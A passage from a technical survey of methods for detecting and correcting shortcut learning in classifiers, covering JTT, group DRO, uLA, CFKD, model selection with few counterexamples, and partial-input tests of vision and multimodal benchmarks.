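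An imperfect list can still change what the second model learns. Originally, waterbirds make up 1.6% of the birds on land and 85% of those on water, so the background nearly determines the label. Liu and colleagues chose λ = 100 for Waterbirds. With the counts above, that raises the share of waterbirds to about 56% on land and lowers it to about 68% on water. The background then only weakly predicts the label, so the second model has to use the bird.

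### Related algorithms

Learning from Failure, the method of Nam and colleagues, trains two networks side by side. The first uses a loss that makes it concentrate on examples it already finds easy. If p is the probability it gives to the true label, the loss is (1 − p^q)/q, and the gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.5, an example at p = 0.9 has three times the influence, relative to ordinary training, of an example at p = 0.1. The second network gives each example the weight

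W = L_biased / (L_biased + L_second),

where the two terms are the networks' current losses on it. If the biased network's loss is 3 and the second network's is 1, the weight is 0.75. If the losses are 0.1 and 0.9, it is 0.1. The special loss is essential. On the coloured digits, the method reached 74.0% accuracy with it but 49.9% when the first network used the ordinary loss, which is no better than standard training.

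CVaR DRO (conditional value at risk, distributionally robust optimisation) trains only one model, for the worst case over a range of possible data distributions. At each step, it minimises the average loss over the fraction α of examples that currently have the highest loss. If α is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, this average is at least as high as the average loss on any group, so reducing it limits the loss even on groups that nobody has identified.

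The main difference from JTT is that the set of hard examples keeps changing. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues used α = 0.2, or about 959 images. Waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of that set during training, and at times the set contained only about a fifth of all waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1% when they recomputed JTT's error set every 10 passes and to 72.1% when they did so every 20, but it was 88.6% when they did so every 50. A plausible reason is that counterexamples leave the set once the model classifies them correctly, and ordinary hard images replace them, but Liu and colleagues leave the explanation open.

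*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) introduces EIIL, which uses the first model to divide the training data into two artificial environments. It seeks the division that makes the relationship between the model's predictions and the labels differ most between the two. It measures this by calculating how strongly each environment's loss would respond if the model's outputs were multiplied by a single number. Suppose the first model classifies birds using only the background. To reduce its loss, it would need to be more confident in an environment where the background always matches the bird, and to reverse its answers in one where the background never matches. The best division therefore puts the counterexamples in one environment and everything else in the other. A second training method then looks for a model that works in both.

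EIIL's failure on the MCOLOR digits showed that this works only if the first model has learned the shortcut. Creager and colleagues varied the label noise in a two-class version of the coloured digits. With more than 20% of labels flipped, colour predicted the label better than shape did, the first model used colour, and EIIL worked. With fewer than 10% flipped, a model trained the standard way learned the shape and did well, while EIIL did badly because it treated the shape as the feature to avoid. When they supplied a hand-written colour classifier as the first model, EIIL did well at every noise level.

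Group DRO, by contrast, needs a group label for every training example. Sagawa and colleagues designed it to minimise the highest average loss of any group:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) over the n_g examples in group g.

Group DRO keeps a weight for each group, raises it exponentially when the group's loss is high, and scales the group's updates to the model by that weight. This doesn't help much once a network has memorised the training examples in every group, because all the training losses are then close to zero. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% with ordinary settings and 84.6% with a strong penalty on large weights in the network. Adding a term C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group, raised this to 90.5% by accounting for greater overfitting in small groups.

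### Results on four datasets

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on Waterbirds and three larger datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and gender is the shortcut. In MultiNLI, negation words are a shortcut to the label "contradiction". In CivilComments, the task is to identify toxic online comments, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are the shortcut. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

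| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | No | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

JTT closed an average of 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. Average accuracy fell somewhat, from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds. EIIL isn't in this comparison, but in its own paper it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.3% to 78.7%.

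Standard training scores higher here than the 60.0% reported by Sagawa and colleagues because Liu and colleagues tuned every method, including standard training, on validation data with group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) therefore classifies JTT and EIIL as methods that rely on validation group labels, and JTT's advantage largely disappears without those labels.

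Newer methods do better with the same information. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.9% on Waterbirds for its own method, POTER, compared with 83.8% for JTT and 90.6% for group DRO.

### Signals from fully trained models

Choosing when to stop training the first model is awkward, and two later methods avoid it. One of them, AFR, by Qiu and colleagues, trains a model to convergence on 80% of the training data and uses its errors on the other 20%. The model hasn't memorised those examples, so it still gets many of the counterexamples among them wrong. AFR then retrains only the network's last layer on the 20%, weighting each example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is again the probability given to the true label, and correcting for class size. At γ = 4.4, an example with p = 0.05 gets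 about 52 times the weight of one with p = 0.95. On Waterbirds, this weighting raised the counterexamples' share of the total weight to 46%.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, August 2026) proposed a test for finding counterexamples among the training images even after the network has fitted them all. The test blurs each image and flags it if the converged network's predicted label changes. Kumar reasons that the network classifies ordinary images by a shared rule but memorises counterexamples one by one, which makes its answers on them fragile. On Waterbirds, the test flagged 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water.

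In total, the blur test flagged 462 images, 169 of them counterexamples, for a precision of 36.6% and a recall of 70.4%. Kumar's figures cover both kinds of counterexample, whereas JTT's 19.1% and 87.5% cover only waterbirds on land. Over both kinds, JTT's precision is about 46% and its recall about 49%. The blur test therefore finds more of the counterexamples but flags more images to check. This comparison is rough because the two networks were trained differently.

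Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and trained a new network on the four resulting sets, sampling each equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with the true groups. The procedure uses no group labels at any stage. The results come from one dataset, one random seed and one blur size.

The type of perturbation may matter more than the test's rationale implies. A strong blur removes the fine detail of a bird but leaves the colour of the sea or forest behind it. The network could then fall back on the background, which would change its answer on exactly the images where the background and bird don't match. If this is partly why the test works, a blur may be less useful when the shortcut is a chest drain, because it could erase the thin tube along with the signs of disease.

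### Using the error set as a detector

A developer can also inspect the error set without training a second model. A random sample of 257 Waterbirds images would contain about three waterbirds on land, while JTT's error set contains 49. The pattern is clearer when the errors are sorted by label. About 68 of the 72 landbirds in the error set have water behind them, compared with 5% of all landbirds, so a developer might well notice the background without having suspected it. Nam and colleagues suggest using hard examples in this way to discover unknown biases. The radiologist who noticed that missed pneumothorax cases often lacked a drain did much the same with test errors. The developer still has to recognise what the errors have in common, which is easier with a forest background than with a slight difference in image contrast.

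A rare class can fill the error set and hide the shortcut. Only 23% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds, and Liu and colleagues suspect this is why so many waterbirds on water end up in the error set. The problem is worse in CivilComments. Toxic comments appear in the error set about 8.5 times as often as in the training data, and the figure is almost the same for every identity they mention. Non-toxic comments are nearly absent. A reader of this error set would learn that the model misses toxic comments, but not that it associates certain identities with toxicity. Balancing the two labels alone achieved about the same worst-group accuracy as group DRO on this dataset.

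An example can be useful for retraining without being evidence of a shortcut. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead replaced each error with a random image from the same group, it fell only to 86.0%. JTT's retraining therefore depends mainly on the mix of groups in the error set, but a person looking for a shortcut needs individual images that show it.

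Some training errors are hard cases rather than counterexamples. On MultiNLI, the group with the lowest accuracy is sentence pairs that contain a negation but are neither contradictory nor entailed. These pairs make up 1.0% of the training data and 2.2% of the error set, so someone who reads 100 errors will find about two of them.

Wrong labels are a bigger problem. If 10% of the labels in Waterbirds are flipped at random, the errors of a model that uses only the background will include about 216 correctly labelled counterexamples and 456 mislabelled ordinary images. With 30% flipped, the numbers are 168 and 1,367, so only 11% of the errors are real counterexamples. A person can discard a photograph of a sparrow labelled "waterbird", but an algorithm that uses only the loss will give it extra weight. In the experiments of Jo and colleagues, AFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from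 88.3% to 58.7% with 10% label noise and 52.9% with 30%. Group DRO fell from 90.6% to 52.2% at 30%, even though it uses group labels.

POTER, the paper's own method, still reached 85.3%. It doesn't use the loss, and instead compares each training image with validation images from the groups where the shortcut fails. A mislabelled sparrow in a forest doesn't look much like a real waterbird in a forest, so it gets a low weight. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how each training example affects performance on a small set with group labels. Almost all mislabelled examples from the rare groups got weights close to zero, and accuracy fell only slightly with up to 40% of the labels flipped. Both methods need group labels, so they can correct a known shortcut but can't discover a new one.

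### When the training data contain no counterexamples

These methods become less effective as counterexamples get rarer. On the coloured digits, the accuracy of Learning from Failure fell from 85.4% when 5% of the training images were counterexamples to 63.4% when 0.5% were. The accuracy of standard training fell further, from 77.6% to 35.3%. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) tries to improve the search at correlations above 99% by keeping only the hardest errors of a deliberately biased model.

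Under complete correlation, a model that follows the shortcut makes no errors, so its errors can't reveal counterexamples. A real network may still get some images wrong, perhaps because the bird is small or partly hidden, but every waterbird among them will be on water and every landbird on land. Copying those images a hundred times won't train the second model to ignore the background. EIIL can't separate out the cases where the shortcut fails, because there are none. Group DRO has only two groups left, one for each label, so it can balance the labels but can't separate the bird from the background.

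Roder and Schweighofer tested this by removing all 240 counterexamples from the Waterbirds training set. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test images, which still included counterexamples.

| Method | With the 240 counterexamples | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| AFR | 78.6% | 22.2% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |

Without counterexamples, both corrective methods did worse than standard training. The methods that still worked in this experiment edited the images to separate the birds from their backgrounds.

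Nam and colleagues explicitly assume that the training data contain counterexamples, and say this is true in real applications. The two-source COVID-19 datasets are an exception. A developer who finds no pattern in the error set can't conclude that the model is free of shortcuts, because the data may contain no case in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

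## Choosing a model when the validation set has the same correlation

Methods that learn from a first model's errors require choosing settings, such as how long to train that model and how strongly to penalise large weights. Developers usually train many versions and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy. If the validation set has the same correlation as the training data, this tends to favour a version that relies on the shortcut. Just Train Twice (JTT) retrains on a first model's errors, and Learning from Failure trains a second network alongside a biased one. Neither needs group labels in training, but their good results depend on group labels in validation.

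### Tuning for average accuracy

Liu and colleagues tuned three such methods twice, once for worst-group and once for average accuracy on the validation set. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test images.

| Dataset and tuning target | JTT | Learning from Failure | CVaR DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | 86.7% | 78.0% | 75.9% |
| Waterbirds, tuned for average | 62.5% | 44.1% | 62.0% |
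| CelebA, tuned for worst group | 81.1% | 77.2% | 64.4% |
| CelebA, tuned for average | 40.6% | 24.4% | 36.1% |

Standard training reaches 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA when tuned for worst-group accuracy. All three methods score lower than that when tuned for average accuracy.

Rare groups count for very little in the average. The Waterbirds validation and test sets show each type of bird equally often on land and on water, but the average accuracies in the paper appear to use the training proportions as weights. For standard training, the four group accuracies give

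0.012 × 72.6% + 0.038 × 73.3% + 0.220 × 96.3% + 0.730 × 99.3% ≈ 97.3%,

which is the published average. A plain average over the test images would be about 86%. If Liu and colleagues weighted validation accuracy in the same way, tuning for the average amounted to validating on data with the training correlation. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2%, so JTT's fall from 86.7% to 62.5% costs only 0.3 percentage points of average accuracy. A gain of 0.4 points on landbirds on land makes up for it.

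Tuning for average accuracy typically selected a weaker penalty on large weights and more passes through the data. Both make it easier for a network to use the background and memorise the exceptions, which gives high accuracy on ordinary images but not on new counterexamples. A strong penalty or stopping early makes memorising harder, so the extra copies of counterexamples lead the network to rely on the bird itself. This somewhat lowers accuracy on images where the background predicts the right label. With group labels in validation, the best penalty for JTT on Waterbirds was 10,000 times the best one for standard training.

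Stopping training early can greatly change a model's worst-group accuracy. In *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*, Roburin, Corbière and colleagues (2022) trained JTT on CelebA without stopping early. Their model had a worst-group accuracy of 56.0% and an average accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 81.1% and 88.0% for the early-stopped model reported by Liu and colleagues. A developer who saw only the averages would have chosen the model with the lower worst-group accuracy. Roburin and colleagues object to the early-stopped model because they think a good model should do well on both measures.

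Some methods depend on group labels indirectly. Roburin and colleagues point out that EIIL, which infers environments from a first model's behaviour, took its training settings from the original group DRO paper, where they were chosen using true group labels. Recent comparisons still rely on such labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the final version of every method by worst-group accuracy, including methods that otherwise use no group labels. This applies the same selection rule to every method, but a developer without group labels shouldn't expect the same results.

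The validation set can be small if it contains enough counterexamples. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues cut the validation set from 1,199 images to 119, but fell to 76.0% with about 60. If waterbirds are as common in validation as in training, 119 images include about 14 waterbirds on land. A validation set with the training correlation would need about 1,200 images to include that many.

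### Splitting the validation set by a biased model's predictions

*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to choose settings without group labels. The method, uLA, first pretrains a network on the training images with self-supervised learning, which teaches it to match altered copies of the same image without using the labels. It then freezes the network and trains a linear classifier on top to predict the labels. Such a simple classifier tends to use the easiest feature and has little capacity to memorise exceptions, so its predictions can stand in for the shortcut.

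Let S(y, b) be the set of validation cases with true label y for which the biased model predicts b. With K labels there are K² such cells, and the score of a candidate model f is

score(f) = (1/K²) · Σ over all y and b of [ (1/|S(y, b)|) · Σ over x in S(y, b) of 1(f(x) = y) ],

where 1(f(x) = y) is 1 if f classifies x correctly and 0 otherwise. The score is the accuracy in each cell, averaged over the cells. For tasks with few labels, Tsirigotis and colleagues prefer the lowest cell accuracy to the average.

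Suppose a hospital validates two models on 1,000 scans, half of them with a collapsed lung. The biased model detects chest drains, and 5% of the scans are counterexamples. Model A relies mostly on the drain and model B mostly on the air around the lung.

| True label | Biased model's prediction | Scans | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 475 | 470 (98.9%) | 440 (92.6%) |
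| Positive | Negative | 25 | 5 (20.0%) | 21 (84.0%) |
| Negative | Positive | 25 | 5 (20.0%) | 21 (84.0%) |
| Negative | Negative | 475 | 470 (98.9%) | 440 (92.6%) |
| Ordinary accuracy | | 1,000 | 95.0% | 92.2% |
| Average over the cells | | | 59.5% | 88.3% |

Ordinary accuracy favours model A, while the average over the cells favours model B by a wide margin.

Suppose the biased model classifies all 1,000 scans correctly. The two middle cells are then empty, and the formula divides by zero. Leaving them out reduces the score to the average accuracy over the two labels, which is 95.0% for model A and 92.2% for model B, so the hospital would choose model A after all. Tsirigotis and colleagues warn that this can happen when the biased model is a conventionally trained network, because it may fit the training set completely. They ran two searches over settings on a ten-class image dataset in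 which the shortcut was a type of image corruption and 1% of training images were counterexamples. The score's correlation with group-balanced test accuracy was 0.82 when the biased model was the pretrained network and linear classifier, and 0.69 when it was a conventionally trained network. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly.

If the validation set has no counterexamples, a drain detector makes no errors on it, so the cells are also empty. If a cell has only one scan, in this example it would have the same weight as a cell with 475, so getting that one scan right or wrong would change the model's score by 25 percentage points.

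uLA also uses the biased predictions in training. It adds a term to the network's score for each label, the logarithm of how often that label occurs with the biased model's prediction, and drops the term after training. The term already accounts for what the shortcut predicts, so the network has to learn the rest. uLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA without any group labels. JTT, with group labels in validation, reached 86.0% and 81.1% in the same comparison. The Waterbirds result is a weak test of the criterion, because half of the validation images there are counterexamples.

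Roburin and colleagues form the groups by clustering images on texture and colour statistics, instead of using a model's predictions, and then splitting each cluster by label. They choose the settings that maximise the lowest accuracy among the resulting groups. On CelebA, this raised their method's worst-group accuracy to 80.3%, from 77.9% with settings taken from the group DRO paper. If the validation set has no images of waterbirds on land, clustering can't create that group either.

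### Combinations missing from both training and validation

Tsirigotis and colleagues also tested what happens when some combinations appear in neither the training nor the validation data. They used photographs of a robotic arm holding objects of six shapes and six colours, and the task was to name the shape. In the 180,000 training images and 18,000 validation images, each shape came in only two, three, four or five of the colours. The 54,000 test images covered all 36 combinations equally. The table gives accuracy on the test images.

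| Colours per shape in training and validation | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test images with a familiar combination | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 31.2% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 82.2% |
| Standard training | 31.9% | 47.7% | 71.9% | 83.1% |
| JTT | 31.9% | 48.9% | 67.8% | 83.3% |
| uLA | 59.6% | 80.5% | 91.1% | 98.1% |

A model that gets every familiar combination right and every new one wrong scores exactly the share in the second row. Group DRO, standard training and JTT scored close to this. With two colours per shape, each colour also occurs with only two shapes, so a network can use the colour to rule out the other four, which always include the true shape of an object in a new combination. This may be why accuracy on new combinations was apparently close to zero, when random guessing would get one in six right. If uLA got all the familiar combinations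 right, its 59.6% corresponds to about 39% on the new ones.

Group labels couldn't help with choosing settings here, because the validation images included none of the missing combinations. uLA's own criterion didn't produce its advantage either. When Tsirigotis and colleagues trained with the true colours instead of the biased model's predictions, the results differed greatly, which indicates that the biased model had not captured colour well. They attribute uLA's improvement over the other methods in this experiment to self-supervised pretraining. In support of this, a plain linear classifier on the pretrained features reached 66.1% on the test images with three colours per shape, compared with 47.7% for standard training of a whole network. The pretraining used only the training images, so it added no new combinations. But on CelebA and the corrupted images, pretraining helped much less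 without the adjusted training.

Even with two colours per shape, the correlation is incomplete, because colour only narrows the answer to two shapes and the network still has to use shape to choose between them. With one colour per shape, colour alone would give perfect accuracy in both training and validation, but the experiment didn't include that case.

### A comparison with two validation images in the smallest groups

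Delzer and Bender kept the correlation in the validation set in their *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They used five datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Tell whether a small red square is dark or bright | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Recognise a smile | Opacity of an added watermark |
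| CelebA Blond | Recognise blond hair | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Detect breast cancer metastases in tissue | Colour cast of each hospital's images |
| Follicles | Tell primordial from growing ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle |

Every dataset except Follicles was sampled in two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut agrees with the label in 98% of images, and each of the two groups of counterexamples makes up 1%. In the asymmetric version, the four groups make up 25%, 25%, 49% and 1%. A 1% group has eight training images and two validation images. Follicles keeps its natural proportions, with about 8% of its 1,507 images in the smallest group.

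They first trained a standard network on each dataset and kept the version with the highest ordinary validation accuracy. On symmetric Camelyon17, this version scored 99.0% in validation. Its average group accuracy on the test images, the mean of its accuracies on the four groups, was only 55.3%, and its worst-group accuracy was 9.2%. They then tried to correct each network with group DRO and four other methods:

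- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on equally many images from each group. That meant 32 images in total, or 372 for Follicles.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits images until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the true label has changed. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training set with its original label.

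CFKD needs the teacher but no group labels. In these experiments, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data instead of a human expert. The other four methods used the true group labels in one run and labels inferred with SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of what the network relied on, in another. The table gives average group accuracy on the test images. Where it gives two figures, the first is for true labels and the second for inferred ones.

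| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 |
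| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

CFKD did best on six of the nine datasets and was the only method to help much on CelebA Blond. The comparison favours it somewhat, because its teacher was trained on balanced data that the other methods did not use. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged but lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why. DFR often achieved little because the networks had already memorised the 32 images, which left almost no loss to learn from. Its inventors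 recommend using images that the network hasn't trained on. Each row of the table comes from a single starting network, so small differences mean little.

SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender outlined the clusters by hand, and they already knew which shortcut to look for. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, only 20% of the images they assigned to one group of counterexamples belonged there.

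Inferred labels usually lowered accuracy, but RR-ClArC improved from 79.6% to 86.8% on symmetric Squares, where the inferred labels were almost identical to the true ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such fluctuations mainly to model selection. For every method except CFKD, they chose the version with the highest average group accuracy on the validation set. In every dataset except Follicles, the accuracy of each of the smallest groups was based on only two validation images.

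On asymmetric CelebA Blond, P-ClArC scored highest in validation when applied at the network's first layer, but highest on the test images when applied at the sixth. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, the version of RR-ClArC selected with inferred labels reached 57.0% on the test images. Another version, ranked twelfth in validation, did about as well as the best one trained with true labels. The correction had worked in that version despite the poor labels, but the validation score did not reflect this. For RR-ClArC on Follicles with inferred labels, selection was no better than picking a version at random. Selection was more reliable on Squares, where two simple images represent a group fairly well.

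A larger search makes a lucky result more likely. Suppose a model relying on the shortcut has a 10% chance of classifying each of two counterexamples correctly. If errors are independent, it has a 1% chance of getting both right, and the probability that at least one of 200 such models does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Delzer and Bender suggest that group DRO gave steadier results because it had few settings to search over. They conclude that unreliable model selection is a major obstacle to using these methods when counterexamples are scarce.

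### What a handful of counterexamples can show

Two images are too few to estimate a model's accuracy on a group precisely. If the model classifies both correctly, the exact 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on the group is 16% to 100%. If it gets both wrong, the interval is 0% to 84%. In general, with n counterexamples, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/n) when the model gets them all right, and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n) when it gets them all wrong.

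| Counterexamples in the group | Lower limit if all are right | Upper limit if all are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 84% |
| 5 | 48% | 52% |
| 10 | 69% | 31% |
| 20 | 83% | 17% |
| 50 | 93% | 7% |

These limits hold only if the developer didn't use the same cases to choose the model, because a model picked from many candidates may have got them right by luck.

A handful of counterexamples is more useful for exposing a shortcut than for ranking corrected models. A model with 90% accuracy on a group would get five out of five wrong only once in 100,000 times, so five failures are strong evidence of a problem. Five successes are weaker evidence, because a model with 50% accuracy could also produce them. A developer can therefore use a few counterexamples to reject bad models, and compare only a few versions chosen in advance. Cross-validation, which puts each example in the validation set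 in turn, would provide ten held-out counterexamples per group instead of two in the symmetric datasets of Delzer and Bender, but it would require training more networks.

Tuning for overall loss is risky when the validation set has the training correlation, because overall loss is then consistently biased towards models that use the shortcut. It is less noisy than worst-group loss, though, and *ShakyPrepend* (2026), a paper on training one model to serve several groups, recommends tuning for it when data are limited. In the paper's experiments with 260 training examples, tuning for worst-group loss could even produce a higher worst-group loss than tuning for overall loss. With 26,000 examples, tuning for worst-group loss worked as intended.

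If the validation set contains no counterexamples, uLA's criterion is no better than ordinary accuracy, because a model that follows the shortcut gets a perfect score once the empty cells are left out. CFKD instead measures feedback accuracy, the share of edited images where the teacher agrees that the label has changed. If a network changes its answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" on 100 edited faces, and the teacher sees a smile in only 30, its feedback accuracy is 30%. The other 70 edits may have changed only the watermark. The reliability of this measure depends on the quality of the teacher and the edited images. According to Delzer and Bender, earlier work found that CFKD can reduce reliance on a shortcut even under complete correlation.

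A developer can also choose a training method in advance, such as self-supervised pretraining, and use validation only to check that the model handles ordinary cases. In the experiment with shapes and colours, pretraining greatly improved accuracy on new combinations, but measuring that improvement required test images that broke the correlation.

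## Tests that break the correlation on purpose

When every available dataset shares the shortcut, a developer can still test for reliance on it by altering the inputs. The developer can delete the part of the input that should determine the answer and check whether a model still gets the answer right, or change only the suspected shortcut and see whether the model's answer changes. Neither test requires counterexamples in the data, so both can work even when the shortcut and the correct answer always occur together.

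### Deleting the part that should matter

Suppose only part A of each input should determine the label. In a partial-input test, the developer trains a model on the rest, part B, and compares its accuracy on held-out data with the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. If the model is clearly more accurate, B contains information about the label, so a model could do well without A. The developer doesn't have to know what that information is, and a stronger correlation between B and the label makes it easier to detect.

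An early example comes from natural language inference, where a model judges one sentence (the hypothesis) against another (the premise), so the hypothesis alone shouldn't be enough. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI, a large dataset written by crowdworkers, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets of MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label gives 34% on SNLI, according to *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020).

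Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, applied the same idea to COVID-19 datasets that take their positive and negative images from different sources. They covered the centre of each X-ray with a black square, which hid most of the lungs, and trained a network to recognise which of four datasets the image came from. Its AUC was at least 0.92 for every pair of datasets. They then used the same masked images to train networks to separate COVID-19 images from others, and tested them on negative images from a source absent from training. The AUC was between 0.36 and 0.68, so this split removed much, but not all, of the advantage of recognising the source.

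The developer must be able to separate the part of the input that should matter from the rest. A chest drain often crosses the same area of the X-ray as the collapsed lung, so a black square placed there would hide both.

### Benchmarks that models can answer without the image or the question

Many benchmarks for multimodal models, which take both text and images, consist of multiple-choice questions about a picture. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, on six image and video benchmarks, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average and often described pictures they had not been given.

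This ratio somewhat exaggerates the problem because it counts lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of microscopy questions correctly without images (456 of 1,042) and 61.5% with them, a ratio of 71%. Guessing among five options gives 20%, so the text alone accounts for (43.8 − 20)/(61.5 − 20), or 57%, of the model's accuracy above chance.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the 573,000 public training questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On a held-out test set, the model outscored every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model was a year older than the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the questions. The training and test questions evidently share patterns that reveal the answers.

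The wording of a blind test also affects its results. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Developers who use this wording to find questions that can be answered without an image may therefore miss some.

A model can answer without the image because it knows a lot about the world or because it has learned patterns in a particular benchmark. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separate these explanations. They divide a test set into five parts, train a text-only model on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until they have scored every question. They then compare the result with the model's score before this training.

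| Benchmark | Score before training | Score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use questions generated from templates, which left strong patterns. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2", and in CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases. MMMU has university-level questions and few patterns of this kind, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the image, probably from general knowledge. That knowledge would be useful on other questions, unlike the habit of answering "2", but in both cases the score is a poor measure of the model's visual ability.

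Some models can score well above chance on multiple-choice benchmarks without seeing the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options alone. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%, and 51% on MMMU-Pro, where it also didn't see the image.

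Later audits found similar problems in many other datasets. *MMGist* (2026) reports that five recent models answered 66.7% of AI2D's questions about diagrams without seeing the diagrams. *ASTERISM* (2026) audited 32,688 questions about sets of images, drawn from 19 benchmarks, and found that a single image was enough to answer 21.2% of them and the question alone was enough for another 3.0%.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) applied partial-input tests to benchmarks that test whether a model notices that a picture can't answer a question. In one subset, the text alone separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 100%, because the designers had made the unanswerable ones by removing options or filling in templates. In another, the image alone separated them with the same AUC, because masking part of a picture left visible traces.

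A test designer can remove the questions that a partial-input model answers well. Brown and colleagues used simple answer statistics to remove 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench. For a video model fine-tuned on similar questions, the score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without vision and from 57.1 to 48.7 with vision. The gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap unchanged on average.

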